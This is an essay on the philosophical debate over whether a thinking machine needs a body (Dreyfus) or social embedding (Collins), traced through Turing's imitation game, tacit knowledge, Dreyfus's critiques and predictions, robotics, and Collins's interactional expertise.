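# Does a thinking machine need a body, or a place in society? The embodiment and social embedding debate and the Turing Test

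## Turing's test and what it leaves out

The embodiment and social embedding debate is a dispute in the philosophy and sociology of artificial intelligence (AI) over what a machine would need before it could think, or at least converse, as people do. Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher, argued that it would need a body, because a machine that cannot sense and act in the world cannot be intelligent. Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, claims in *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus* (2008) that no machine will pass a well-designed Turing Test until somebody finds a way to embed it in "lived social life", and that it may need only a "minimal body".

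Collins uses "embedding" to mean immersion in the talk and life of a human group, through which a person picks up its ways of speaking and judging, as a child or a newcomer to a trade does. He adds that nobody knows how to do this for a machine. In 2008 he still left open how small the body could be. The test he refers to is the one Turing proposed in 1950, and Turing took care to keep bodies out of it.

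### The rules of the game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss, with a game. In the first version, which involves no machine, a man (A) and a woman (B) sit out of sight of an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which. C can question either of them, and they type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter, so that their voices don't give them away. A tries to make C decide wrongly. If C asks about the length of his hair, for example, he might reply that it is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches. B tries to help C, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. Insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, however, because A can type the same thing.

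Turing then asks whether the interrogator (C) will decide wrongly as often when a machine takes the place of the man (A). To pass, the machine has to fool interrogators as often as a man pretending to be a woman does, but it doesn't have to fool all of them.

Turing's wording leaves it unclear whether the machine should pass for a woman or just for a human being. In *Can machines think?*, Gonçalves finds two gendered variants in Turing's paper, one in which the machine imitates a woman and one in which it imitates a man. He disagrees with philosophers, including Daniel Dennett and Jack Copeland, who take "man" in the second variant to mean any human being. Most people have settled on the simpler reading, now called the Turing Test, in which a judge questions a hidden person and a hidden machine and must say which is the person. Collins and other sociologists still use the name "imitation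 game" for a version played only between people, in which a member of one group pretends to belong to another.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats these figures only as part of the prediction, though they are often taken to define the test. A test with a longer conversation or a higher pass mark is still Turing's test, so Collins's claim depends heavily on what counts as "well-designed".

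Turing limited his test to text because he wanted "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities" of a person. Even if chemists could make perfect artificial skin, he saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in it. He thought a machine should not be marked down for doing badly in a beauty competition, just as a man should not be marked down for losing a race against an aeroplane. The players may brag about their strength or heroism, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations".

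The typed format of Turing's test hides the players' bodies from the judge, but it leaves open what a player must have experienced to answer well. A judge could ask how to carry a full cup of tea upstairs in the dark, and a good answer might require having a body, even if the judge never sees it. A related concern appears in Turing's estimate of the storage a machine would need. He would have been surprised if playing the game took more than 10^9 binary digits, "at any rate against a blind man". He supposed that the brain uses most of its capacity to keep visual impressions, and a machine whose human rival had never seen anything could presumably do without them.

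### Turing on bodies and company

Two years earlier Turing had written *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory that remained unpublished in his lifetime. It contains the first form of the game, in which a poor chess player tries to tell whether the opponent in the next room is another poor player or a man working through a chess program on paper. It also contains Turing's most direct remarks on whether a thinking machine needs a body.

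Turing wrote that one way to build a thinking machine would be to take a whole man and replace him part by part with cameras, microphones, wheels and an electronic brain. The machine would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, which would put ordinary citizens in some danger, and it would still have no contact with food, sex or sport. Turing called this probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (Temtsin and Bartneck, 2026) recounts that he rejected it because it was too slow and impractical. He proposed working instead on a brain more or less without a body, with organs of sight, speech and hearing at most.

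Turing left the body out because including it seemed impractical. He had no argument that bodies are irrelevant to thought, and he acknowledged the drawback of omitting them, since learning languages would be the most impressive thing a machine could do but seemed to depend "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible". *Incomputability after Alan Turing* (2013) quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who rates Turing's 1948 report above the famous 1950 paper partly because it distinguishes embodied from disembodied intelligence.

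By 1950 Turing was less worried about a machine's lack of a body. He suggested programming something like a child's mind and then educating it. The child machine would have no legs and perhaps no eyes, but he wrote that "we need not be too concerned" about that. He cited Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, as evidence that education can go ahead so long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions "by some means or other".

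Turing's example of Helen Keller is weaker than he made it sound. Keller could touch, smell, taste and walk about, and her teacher reached her by spelling words into her hand. Her case shows that a person can do without sight and hearing, but a pupil with no senses at all, connected to its teacher by a wire, is a different case. Turing didn't rely entirely on her example, since on the last page of the paper he says it might be best to buy the machine the finest sense organs available and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He didn't know whether that or chess was the better start, and thought people should try both. *Child machines* (Proudfoot, 2017) describes how builders of "socially intelligent" robots have since taken up the idea of a child machine that sees and hears.

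Turing was much firmer about the need for company. An isolated man, he wrote in 1948, "does not develop any intellectual power". He must live among other people and absorb their techniques for the first twenty years of his life. Sterrett's *Turing and the Integration of Human and Machine Intelligence* draws attention to these passages and to a related thought experiment about wolves. Turing saw little reason to think that a single wolf would benefit from a mutation that gave it a human cortex. If the mutation spread through a small community of wolves that already had speech, there might be some advantage, because they could pass information down the generations. He even said that the search for new techniques is the work of the human community as a whole, not of individuals.

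Turing thought a human being needed twenty years of immersion among people, but his 1950 paper only jokes about how a machine might get the same. The machine could not be sent to school "without the other children making excessive fun of it", so it would need private tuition. Sterrett suggests that a single tutor may be enough for some purposes, because the tutor grew up in society and brings that background to the teaching. She may be right, but being drilled by a tutor is far from immersion, and Turing never explained why a machine could manage with so much less than a human being.

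In a 1952 radio discussion, the mathematician Max Newman took Turing's test to mean that nobody may "go behind the scenes and criticise the method" by which the machine gets its answers, and Turing agreed, as Proudfoot (2020) reports in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications*. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) adds the condition that a machine qualifies only if it learned to play and nobody engineered it specifically to pass. The two are compatible, since Newman's rule concerns how a machine computes a reply and the 2025 condition concerns how it acquired the ability. But a judge who sees only typed answers cannot check how the machine acquired its ability, which is what Dreyfus and Collins disagree about.

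### Knowledge that nobody can write down

In 1948 Turing thought language was out of reach for machines, but he built his 1950 test on conversation. Gonçalves traces the change to arguments Turing had in Manchester in 1949, including one with the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. At a seminar that October, Turing was still using chess as his example. This did not impress Polanyi, because the rules of chess can be specified. He later wrote that a machine can perform any art "to the extent to which the rules of the art can be specified".

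Polanyi called the rest tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that its holder cannot fully state as rules or facts. Most people who can ride a bicycle do not know how they keep it upright. Turing noted in 1948 that speakers learn irregular verbs by long experience and come to apply very complicated rules "without being able to enunciate them at all".

Much tacit knowledge belongs to groups as well as to individuals. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein used the phrase "form of life" for the shared practices and language in which words have their meaning. To understand the word "apology", you need to know its definition, but also when people owe one and which ones are too glib to count. You learn this by living among people who apologise.

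In the rule-based AI of Dreyfus's day, programmers wrote down facts about the world and rules for reasoning with them, and the computer applied the rules. A medical program might hold hundreds of rules such as "if the patient has this symptom and that test result, suspect this infection". Critics came to call this approach GOFAI, for "good old-fashioned AI", and objected that if skill and common sense are largely tacit, programmers cannot write them down.

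Turing had considered a version of this complaint before the field existed. Drivers may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but that rule doesn't cover a fault that shows both at once. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every eventuality, but denied that this meant people are not machines. He distinguished rules of conduct, which someone can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature as they apply to a body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". A person or a machine might obey a complete set of laws of behaviour without having a complete set of rules of conduct.

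Large language models are machines of roughly that sort. Each is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that a training program tunes until the network predicts text well. Developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers, and often on images and sound. The arithmetic is fixed and exact, but no programmer wrote rules for how to apologise or tell a joke.

According to Collins, everyone in the debate, including Dreyfus, holds that intelligence implies a store of tacit knowledge "that cannot be acquired through formal means". They disagree about how one acquires it. Dreyfus stresses the body and has little to say about society. Collins holds, "more-or-less", that immersion in a society's language is enough for fluency in it, even when the talk is about practical matters. This summary comes from one party to the debate, but on this account the two disagree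 less than they seem to. Collins even suggests that the key question may be how much of a body one needs to be embedded in a society at all.

"Formal means" is ambiguous. If it means learning from explicit rules and facts, the shared premise counts against rule-based AI but mostly not against language models. If it means any procedure a computer can carry out step by step, then training a neural network is a formal means too, and the premise rules out today's models before the argument about bodies and society begins. The narrower meaning is more useful here because the broader one assumes much of what is in dispute.

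### Passing, thinking and taking part

People who argue about whether machines need bodies often conflate what a machine needs to pass the test, to be intelligent, and to take part in human practices. A machine could meet one of these requirements without meeting the others.

A machine could be intelligent and still fail Turing's test. Turing himself noted that a man pretending to be a computer would be given away at once by his slow arithmetic, and that a thinking machine might likewise fail to pass for a man. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does in fact play well. The Stanford Encyclopedia stresses that passing is meant as good evidence of intelligence, not as a requirement for it. A machine that refused on principle to lie, for example, would lose as soon as the judge asked whether it was a machine. In *Moving Beyond the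 Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Robert French argues that a machine which "has not experienced the world as we have" cannot, in essence, pass, but that building intelligent machines is still a perfectly sensible goal.

Whether a machine could pass without being intelligent is more contested. The philosopher Ned Block imagined one that only looks up a stored reply to whatever the judge has typed. It would talk sensibly, but most people feel it would understand nothing. Proudfoot thinks this kind of objection misreads Turing. On her account, he treated intelligence somewhat like colour. Just as a thing is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions, a computer is intelligent if it appears so to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game. If she is right, passing was enough for Turing to count a machine as intelligent. Anyone who agrees with Dreyfus that intelligence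 depends on having a body that copes with the world has no reason to accept that concept.

Turing's test does not require a machine to take part in the activities it discusses. The interrogator cannot ask for practical demonstrations, so a player can talk about surgery without being able to perform it. A two-year-old takes part in family life every day but would do very badly in a conversation by teleprinter. Taking part also depends partly on other people, as in Turing's joke that a machine sent to school would be made fun of by the other children.

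Dreyfus's thesis is about being intelligent, whereas Collins's 2008 claim is about passing the Turing test. Judges in some recent tests have mistaken language models for people. If such a test was well designed, Collins has to say either that training on human text had embedded the machine in social life after all or that he was wrong. A defender of Dreyfus can reply that the machine passed without being intelligent, but then has to explain what, other than good conversation, would count as evidence of intelligence.

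## The view that intelligence needs a body

Dreyfus stated his thesis in the title of a 1967 paper, "Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent". He argued it at length in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which he reissued with long new introductions in 1979 and 1992. His opponents, the builders of rule-based AI, were confident. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, expected machines to be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Simon admitted that flexible senses and limbs would take much longer to automate than the central nervous system, but Dreyfus asked what would follow if the work of the nervous system depends on the limbs.

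Dreyfus thought the record of AI so far suggested that intelligence needs a body. Computers had done well at logic and abstract problems, which philosophers used to regard as the highest human achievements, but badly at recognising patterns, which both people and animals can do. Philosophers since Plato had mostly treated the body as an obstacle to reason. Dreyfus suspected that what sets people apart from machines is "an involved, self-moving, material body".

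### How skilled people see what matters

Dreyfus's method was phenomenology, the close description of experience, which he took mainly from the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. Someone learning to drive or dance starts by following rules, slowly and awkwardly. Then, Dreyfus writes, "we finally transfer control to the body", and the performance becomes smooth and flexible.

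Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, rejects the reply that the driver still follows rules, only faster and without noticing. He compares it to claiming that anyone who learned to cycle with training wheels must now be riding on invisible ones. His brother Stuart had described how chess players move beyond rules. A beginner adds up the value of the pieces and works out who controls the centre. A competent player sets a goal and looks at the board with that goal in mind. A grandmaster sees what is at stake almost at once, and "the right response just pops into his or her head".

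On this account, perception is also a skill, and people grasp the whole before the parts. Dreyfus gives the example of a hazy layer on an apple, which looks like dust if you think the apple is wax and like moisture if you think it is fresh. If you reach for a glass of water and get milk by mistake, the first sip tastes of neither. You have to recognize the drink as milk before you can tell whether it is sour.

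Following Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus locates these expectations in the body. To feel silk as silk, you must move your hand in a certain way, or be ready to. A blind man using a cane attends to the things it touches, not to the pressure in his palm. You can recognise a rough surface with your hand, foot or even eyes, without comparing lists of features.

The silk and cane examples support the need for a body better than the milk example does. Tasting milk requires a tongue, but the confusion comes from having expected water, and it isn't obvious that expecting something requires a body.

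### A program with nothing but facts

Dreyfus's best-known difficulty for rule-based AI is how a program can identify which facts are relevant. His example is a bet on a horse race. A program that had each horse's age, jockey, past performance and competition might do better than an average gambler. But the result could also depend on whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. The philosopher Charles Taylor added the example of a jockey whose mother died the day before.

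Programmers could give a program that predicts horse races the fact that people often do less than their best after a close relative dies. The program would still have to find that fact when it was needed, and nobody would think to label it "horse racing", since it could bear on almost anything. Searching by association doesn't help much, because, as Taylor pointed out, a program that looked up everything connected with jockeys, men and horses would end up retrieving facts about centaurs. The program would never finish checking every fact, but it might miss the one that decides the race if it skipped some. If programmers added rules about which facts matter, the program would then have to work out when those rules apply.

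Dreyfus argues that human gamblers avoid this problem because they never face neutral facts. A gambler wants to pick the winner, so anything that might stop a horse from winning stands out, including a name in the obituary column. Such concerns come from human needs, and Dreyfus doubts that a programmer could replace them with a list of goals and priorities, because the list would be one more set of facts for the program to look up.

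Dreyfus also imagines a Martian trying to make sense of life on Earth. If the Martian shared no human purposes, he writes, sorting the relevant from the irrelevant would be as hopeless for it as for the computer. The Martian presumably has a body, so the example suggests that having a body is not enough and that a machine would need concerns close to ours.

### Chairs and surgeons

In the 1970s the AI researcher Marvin Minsky proposed that programs should store everyday knowledge in "frames". A frame describes a typical object or situation and has slots for the details that usually go with it. A program would recognise a chair by matching it against a chair frame. In his 1979 introduction, reprinted in the 1992 edition, Dreyfus objects that the parts of chairs come in all shapes, and that you can recognise the back of a chair only once you have seen that the whole object is a chair.

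Minsky's other suggestion was to define chairs by their function, as "something one can sit on", but that also covers saddles, thrones and toilets. Dreyfus thinks that to recognise a chair you have to know what it is to sit, which involves getting tired and having a body that bends in the right places. If our knees bent backwards like a flamingo's, chairs would be no use to us. People in our culture also know how to get into and out of deck chairs, dentist's chairs and beanbags, how to sit at an interview and how to sit in a bar.

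Much of Dreyfus's chair example is about society. Dreyfus himself says that chairs would not be equipment for sitting in a place without tables, such as traditional Japan, even though people's knees bend the same way there. Collins could therefore use the example nearly as well as Dreyfus can. The example is also less convincing now as a claim about recognition, because neural networks without bodies can identify chairs in photographs. Dreyfus could still say that they label chairs without understanding them.

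Dreyfus draws that kind of distinction in a remark about surgery, which Collins quotes. A person could pick up all the surgeons' talk, Dreyfus says, but understanding surgery also takes the ability to "tell thousands of different cuts from each other" and to know which one is called for. Collins takes this to mean that you must be physically involved in the world to understand it, and hence to speak fluently about it. He disagrees, arguing that someone could learn to talk fluently about the value and purpose of all those cuts without being able to tell them apart on sight. Collins calls this fluency interactional expertise, and claims to have it himself in the physics of gravitational waves.

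But in the words Collins quotes, Dreyfus already concedes that somebody might master how surgeons talk and still not understand surgery. On that reading, the two men disagree about what counts as "understanding", and they could agree that a machine with no hands might pass a Turing Test set by surgeons.

### Are rules the trouble, or the missing body?

If Dreyfus is right that people find what is relevant through their bodies and needs, rather than by searching through facts, then a program made of facts and rules works differently from a person. He also gives good reasons to expect it to work worse. But his argument doesn't show that a body is necessary for finding what is relevant.

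In his 1972 book, Dreyfus argued that a computer running on rules would fail even if it had wheels and mechanical arms, because it would have to calculate every movement, just as it had to calculate every bet. If he was right, giving rule-based AI a body wouldn't have fixed it, so the lack of a body can't be the whole explanation for its failure.

The philosopher Evan Selinger (2008), in *Collins's incorrect depiction of Dreyfus's critique of artificial intelligence*, argues that Collins was wrong to read Dreyfus as criticising every possible form of AI. As Collins restates the argument, Dreyfus can use phenomenology to conclude that rule-based AI cannot succeed because its computers have no bodies, but not that future computers built on different principles would need bodies too. This seems right as a point about method, because describing how it feels to play chess can count against a theory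 of how people play chess but provides very little evidence about machines that nobody has designed yet.

Collins admits that he read Dreyfus that way but says that Dreyfus invited it. He had taken the titles of Dreyfus's papers at face value, and the 1967 title makes no exception for future computers. Collins adds that if Selinger is right about what phenomenology can establish, then "lots of people have misread" Dreyfus.

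Dreyfus's writings support both of them. In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, he accepts that a catalogue of AI's failures "does not prove the impossibility of intelligent machines". In *What Computers Can't Do* he sees no reason in principle why someone could not build an artificial agent with a body, given components sufficiently like a human being's. But he also makes a claim about all AI in the same passage, where he calls pattern recognition a bodily skill basic to all intelligent behaviour and says that whether AI is possible "boils down to" whether there can be an artificial agent with a body.

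If Dreyfus meant only the narrow claim, he was largely right, but his argument doesn't apply to language models, because nobody programs them with rules for conversation. He also disagrees less with Collins on this reading, as Collins points out. If he meant the broad claim, he contradicts Collins, and he needs some reason to think that only a body could give a machine a sense of what matters.

Dreyfus should have been wary of resting his broad claim that intelligence needs a body on the lack of an alternative, because that looks a lot like an argument he criticised in others. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had defended their own approach partly on the ground that nobody had offered a specific competing explanation of intelligence. Dreyfus called this the "what else could it be" defence and was rightly unimpressed by it.

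Selinger still disagrees with Collins about the body itself. In *On interactional expertise*, Selinger and Mix (2004) had already accused Collins of misunderstanding what embodiment is. In a four-part exchange with Collins and Dreyfus, Selinger argued that people need bodies to acquire a language at all, and challenged Collins to show how an entity without one could become fluent. Dreyfus thought both had a point but still held that full understanding requires bodily engagement.

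### Dreyfus on machines that learn

Selinger's narrow reading fits the 1972 book better than the 1992 edition, where Dreyfus offers a separate argument about machines that learn. Neural networks, which had become popular again by then, supported Dreyfus's position in one respect. They turned inputs into suitable outputs without anyone writing down a theory of the subject, which his opponents had said was impossible.

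Dreyfus worried about how a network would generalise. He tells a story, possibly apocryphal, in which the US army trained a network to spot tanks hidden in a forest. It worked well, even on photographs it had not seen before, but it failed on a new set the researchers took later. Someone then noticed that the original pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

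Any two things are alike in endless ways, so a learner needs some sense of which similarities matter. Dreyfus thought people get part of this sense from their anatomy: "thanks to our bodies, we normally see symmetric objects as similar". We would call a machine stupid if it treated mirror images as different and grouped objects by the shadows they cast. Designers can rule out such results in advance, but then the intelligence is theirs rather than the machine's. He concluded that the neural network approach was "getting its deserved chance to fail".

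Dreyfus viewed reinforcement learning more favourably, calling it "a small step in the right direction". In this method, a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. A backgammon program had recently reached the level of a good human tournament player by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself. The rules of backgammon determine who has won, but for other tasks a programmer has to write a formula for how well things are going at each moment. People instead judge this by their desires and emotions, which Dreyfus suggested might depend on having "a biological body socialized into a culture".

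So a learning machine would have to share enough of our concerns and structure to generalise as we do, and he thought building one was "at least as unlikely" as programming common sense by hand. This argument applies to language models, since they are learning machines. But it is a forecast of what engineers would manage to do, and thirty-four years later we can check it.

### What became of the predictions

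Dreyfus revised his forecasts as chess programs improved. The programs were still weak in 1971, but by February 1977 CHESS 4.5 had won the Minnesota Open against strong amateurs. Dreyfus replied in 1979 that it looked at around three million positions, while a master considers fewer than a hundred moves and plays far better. He accepted that a world-champion program was possible in principle, because so little is relevant in chess. But he expected some experts to keep outperforming the best programs in every field where expertise depends on experience.

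In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. Dreyfus could reply that it won by searching vast numbers of positions, which is not how Kasparov played. That reply is weaker against AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind announced in 2017. AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned by playing itself. It examined far fewer positions than other top programs because it used a neural network to select promising moves. This method is closer to Dreyfus's description of how a grandmaster plays, even though AlphaZero had no body.

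Dreyfus's predictions about language fared worse. In the 1972 book he wrote that nobody knew how to begin making a machine that could type out ordinary speech, as phones now do, and that further progress was unlikely. In 1979 he said that a program that answered questions about a restaurant meal had understood nothing until it could also answer whether the waitress was wearing clothes, or whether the customer ate with his mouth or his ear. He also said that a computer would count as intelligent only if it could summarise a short story.

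In 1992 Dreyfus took up an example from Douglas Lenat, whose Cyc project aimed to write out common sense as millions of facts and rules. In "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it," readers take "it" to mean the dog, but if the second sentence is "She smashed it," they take "it" to mean the window. Dreyfus thought that readers work this out by imagining how they would feel and what they could do in Mary's place, which requires a body.

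Today's language models can do all of these things without Cyc's rules, so Dreyfus was right about Lenat, Minsky and Simon. According to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, he said in 2007, "I figure I won and it's over", and he had a good case for saying so about rule-based AI. But he was wrong about neural networks, at least on the tests he had named himself, because a machine can tell what matters in a short story without having a body of its own.

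Dreyfus's defenders still have two replies. First, he treated the ability to summarise a story as necessary for intelligence but never said it was sufficient, so a model could have this ability without being intelligent. Second, the models learn from text written by people with bodies, so some of their ability may depend indirectly on human bodies. The second reply is more interesting, but it gives up the claim in the title of his 1967 paper that the computer itself must have a body.

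### Robots

Some engineers acted on the argument about bodies. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was dissatisfied with robots that built an internal description of a room, planned a route through it and then moved. The description went out of date as soon as somebody moved the furniture. Brooks made robots that kept no such description and continually checked their sensors instead, on the principle that "the best model of the world is the world itself". He began with machines as simple as insects because he thought that perception and movement had to come before higher intelligence. He also said Dreyfus was right that the way people operate in the world depends closely on their bodies.

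Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing it Would Require Making it More Heideggerian*, called Brooks's approach an important advance but was not satisfied, because the robots responded only to a few fixed features of their surroundings, much as ants do, and could not learn that something new had begun to matter. Brooks and the philosopher Daniel Dennett then worked on Cog, a humanoid robot that was supposed to speak, handle objects and look after itself. By 2007 Cog was in a museum, and Dreyfus says it had achieved none of its goals. Dennett said that progress had been slower than expected and blamed a shortage of graduate students. Dreyfus instead repeated his brother's joke that the first monkey to climb a tree could have claimed to be making progress towards the moon.

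Cog's body had cameras for eyes and arms that moved, but Cog did not become intelligent. That doesn't refute Dreyfus, who never said that just any body would be enough. In 2007 he wrote that even with a good computer model of the brain, programmers would also need "a model of a body very much like ours", including its pleasures, pains, ways of moving and cultural background. He thought there was no chance of anyone building this.

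This differs from his demand in 1967. He now asks for a body that exists inside a program, and even speaks of giving the computer "a detailed description of our body". If a good enough description would do, then what the machine lacks is information, which it might get from sensors, from a simulation or from the enormous amount people have written about being hungry, tired and in pain.

Dreyfus's doubts about physical skill have not held up well either. In the 1960s he argued that a computer could hardly work out the movements of a mechanical arm in time to return a ping-pong ball. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, ridiculed this as the best of his "philosophically interesting difficulties". Papert was right on this point, since in 2024 Google DeepMind reported a robot arm that played table tennis at the level of a decent amateur.

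### Who says today that language is not enough

The best-known people now arguing that machines need more than language are pioneers of machine learning. Yann LeCun, who helped invent the networks used to recognise images, left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company building "world models", networks that learn, largely from video and other sensory data, to predict what will happen next in their surroundings. He argues that text carries too little information about the physical world, and that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have read. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, argued in their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience" that AI systems will have to learn mostly from the results of their own actions, because human data can improve them only up to a point.

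These proposals require much less than Dreyfus did, and neither requires a humanlike body. A fixed camera could supply much of what LeCun wants, and Silver and Sutton's learner could act entirely inside a computer, as long as something there responded to its actions. Both proposals also concern abilities that a typed conversation doesn't measure. LeCun's favourite examples are clearing a dinner table and learning to drive in about twenty hours, as a teenager can. A language model could pass any Turing Test without showing that it could do either.

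## The view that intelligence needs social embedding

*Embedded or embodied?* (Collins, 1996) reviews Dreyfus's attack on rule-based AI, *What Computers Still Can't Do*. Collins found the book's arguments and predictions valid but thought Dreyfus had missed the main reason people can do things that the programs couldn't. Dreyfus looked for that reason in each person's body, whereas Collins looked for it in the group the person grows up in.

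Collins agrees with Dreyfus that our talk about chairs depends on knees that bend, but he thinks this is true of the group as a whole. Someone whose knees don't bend can still learn to talk about chairs as well as anyone else by living among people who sit on them.

Collins and his fellow sociologist Robert Evans later named this idea the separation principle. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), they say that a group's form of life comes from its language and practices together, and that the group could not have developed the language without the practices. An individual, however, can come to understand the form of life through the language alone.

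They use "understand" to mean understanding that shows up in conversation, not practical abilities like riding a bicycle, which nobody learns by talking about it. They use "language" to mean the skill of speaking as well as words and grammar, and people pick up that skill mostly without being able to say how. But they also hold that someone who has only talked with practitioners can make technical judgements as good as the practitioners' own. Dreyfus would have rejected this claim, which goes further than saying that an outsider can learn the jargon.

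### The lion cub

Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. Dreyfus attributed this to the lion's body, which gives it a different world from ours. Collins, in the 1996 review, argued instead that we would not understand the lion because "the large majority of its friends and acquaintances had lion-like bodies". He thought that if people brought up a lion cub with the potential to hold conversations, it would learn to recognise chairs as it learned to speak, "in spite of its funny legs". He also thought that a human baby raised by talking lions could learn to speak "lionese".

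The wild lion and the cub have the same kind of body and differ only in who raised them. If a speaker's body determined what it could mean, the cub should baffle us as much as the wild lion does. Most people will feel that the cub would baffle us less, or not at all, though its lion's sense of smell and appetite might still lead it to say some things we find odd.

The weak point is the assumption that the cub could converse at all. In *Interactional Imogen*, Collins (2020) came to think he had passed over this too quickly. Millions of cats and dogs grow up in human homes, in much the same company as human babies, but none has become fluent. Researchers have also raised chimpanzees among people to teach them to speak or sign, with very limited progress. Collins concluded that these animals have the wrong kind of brain, and that the human brain evolved along with upright walking, thumbs and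 speech. So the typical body of a species does matter, because it helped to shape the brain that each member inherits.

This also made Collins qualify his support for Lenat, of the Cyc project, who had cited the fluent speech of Madeleine, a severely disabled woman, as evidence that a computer needs no body. Collins now pointed out that Madeleine, unlike a computer, had inherited a human brain.

Collins's concession is only about where human brains came from. It doesn't follow that something with a suitable brain would also need a suitable body. He still thinks that if engineers could build a machine that worked like a human brain, it could in principle learn any human culture from talk.

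### Three claims about bodies

In a 2000 paper for a volume honouring Dreyfus, Collins divided the claim that intelligence needs a body into separate theses. The social embodiment thesis is that the kind of body typical of a group shapes the group's language and way of life. The individual embodiment thesis is that each member must have and use that kind of body to understand the language. The minimal embodiment thesis is that a member needs only enough of a body to take part in the group's conversation.

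Collins accepts the social and minimal theses and rejects the individual one. In the abstract of *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) goes further and describes an individual learning the language "without the body". That is a slip or an exaggeration, because someone with no body couldn't hear or reply. In *The New Orthodoxy*, Collins (2008) suggests that the minimum body might be a brain, a larynx and ears, or their equivalents, but leaves the list open.

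Collins illustrates the minimal thesis with rabbits. A rabbit that loses a leg runs more slowly and is easier to catch, and one that loses two will soon die. But before it dies, a two-legged male can still father perfectly formed young, because its injuries don't affect what it passes on. Collins thinks that a person's body can similarly be damaged without the damage showing in the language the person speaks.

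The comparison illustrates his view but doesn't support it. Biologists know why a lost leg doesn't alter a rabbit's genes, but Collins and Dreyfus disagree about whether a person's speech is similarly unaffected by what that person's body has been through. Settling the question requires looking at how people with unusual histories talk.

### Arguing with a physicist

Collins's first case was himself. He began interviewing gravitational wave physicists in 1972, and for about ten years from the mid-1990s he spent more time with them than with any other group, including sociologists. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) recalls that he could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help to build the apparatus, but could talk physics with them over dinner and "do a pretty good job of it". He had interactional expertise, which is fluency in what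 he calls a practice language, the way people talk within a particular practice. The physicists also had contributory expertise, the ability to carry out the practice and add to it.

One of Collins's examples is an argument he had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, the American project to detect gravitational waves. A gravitational wave changes the lengths of a detector's two arms by different amounts, and physicists measure the difference with laser light. Their main difficulty is noise, which is anything else that moves the detector's mirrors or disturbs the light. LIGO's detectors were to have arms four kilometres long, and the team had tried the method on a prototype with 40-metre arms. Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, thought the team needed more basic research on noise before it could build the full-size detectors with confidence. Collins put Spero's case to Barish.

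Barish's reply seemed decisive. The prototype could already detect movements of about 10^-19 metres, which was roughly what LIGO required. A gravitational wave changes an arm's length in proportion to that length, so the same noise would matter a hundred times less with arms a hundred times longer. The team only had to build a larger detector, which Barish called "engineering".

In his notes on the transcript, which Collins and Evans reprint, Collins stops here and challenges readers to work out what he should say next. He tells them that anyone who can't has less interactional expertise than he does, however well they think they have followed the physics.

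Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, in which a mirror returns escaping light to the detector. It hadn't, so he asked why the big detectors would need it if only the length mattered. Barish said that they needed more light to deal with shot noise, the random flicker caused by light arriving as separate photons. Collins asked whether power recycling might add noise that the prototype's measurements didn't show. Barish agreed that it might, but said this would be technical noise, which is "boring" and "hard work", and not the fundamental kind that could make the project fail. Collins answered that Barish's predecessor, Robbie Vogt, had found unexpected noise every time the team changed the configuration, but Barish maintained his distinction.

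Collins described his own points as "fleabites" and did not claim to have won. He wrote that nothing depended on his opinion, since Barish had to act on his own judgement and take responsibility for it.

The exchange is good evidence that Collins could follow the physics and find a relevant objection. It is weaker evidence of how he learned to, because he had already heard Spero's side and may have got some of his questions from it. He also chose the passage and wrote the notes himself. Blind tests, in which other physicists mostly failed to tell his answers from a colleague's, avoid at least this last problem.

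Collins also argues more generally that specialists depend on interactional expertise all the time. The person who designs LIGO's mirrors can't do the job of the person who analyses its data, but each has to understand the other's work well enough to fit their own to it. Every physicist is therefore in Collins's position with respect to most of the field. Managers of large projects and scientists who review grant applications are in the same position.

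Collins reports that Dreyfus, by contrast, was forced to say that no sports coach could be any good without having played at the highest level. That is false, since Arrigo Sacchi coached AC Milan to two European Cups without ever having played professional football. He had played as an amateur, though, so his career doesn't count against the weaker view that a coach needs some experience of playing.

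### The strong interactional hypothesis

Collins and Evans turned the idea into the strong interactional hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, someone who has learned only the language of a field, and not its practice, can in principle become so fluent that no test using language alone will distinguish them from a practitioner. They call it a bold conjecture, after the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought scientists should make risky claims and then try to refute them.

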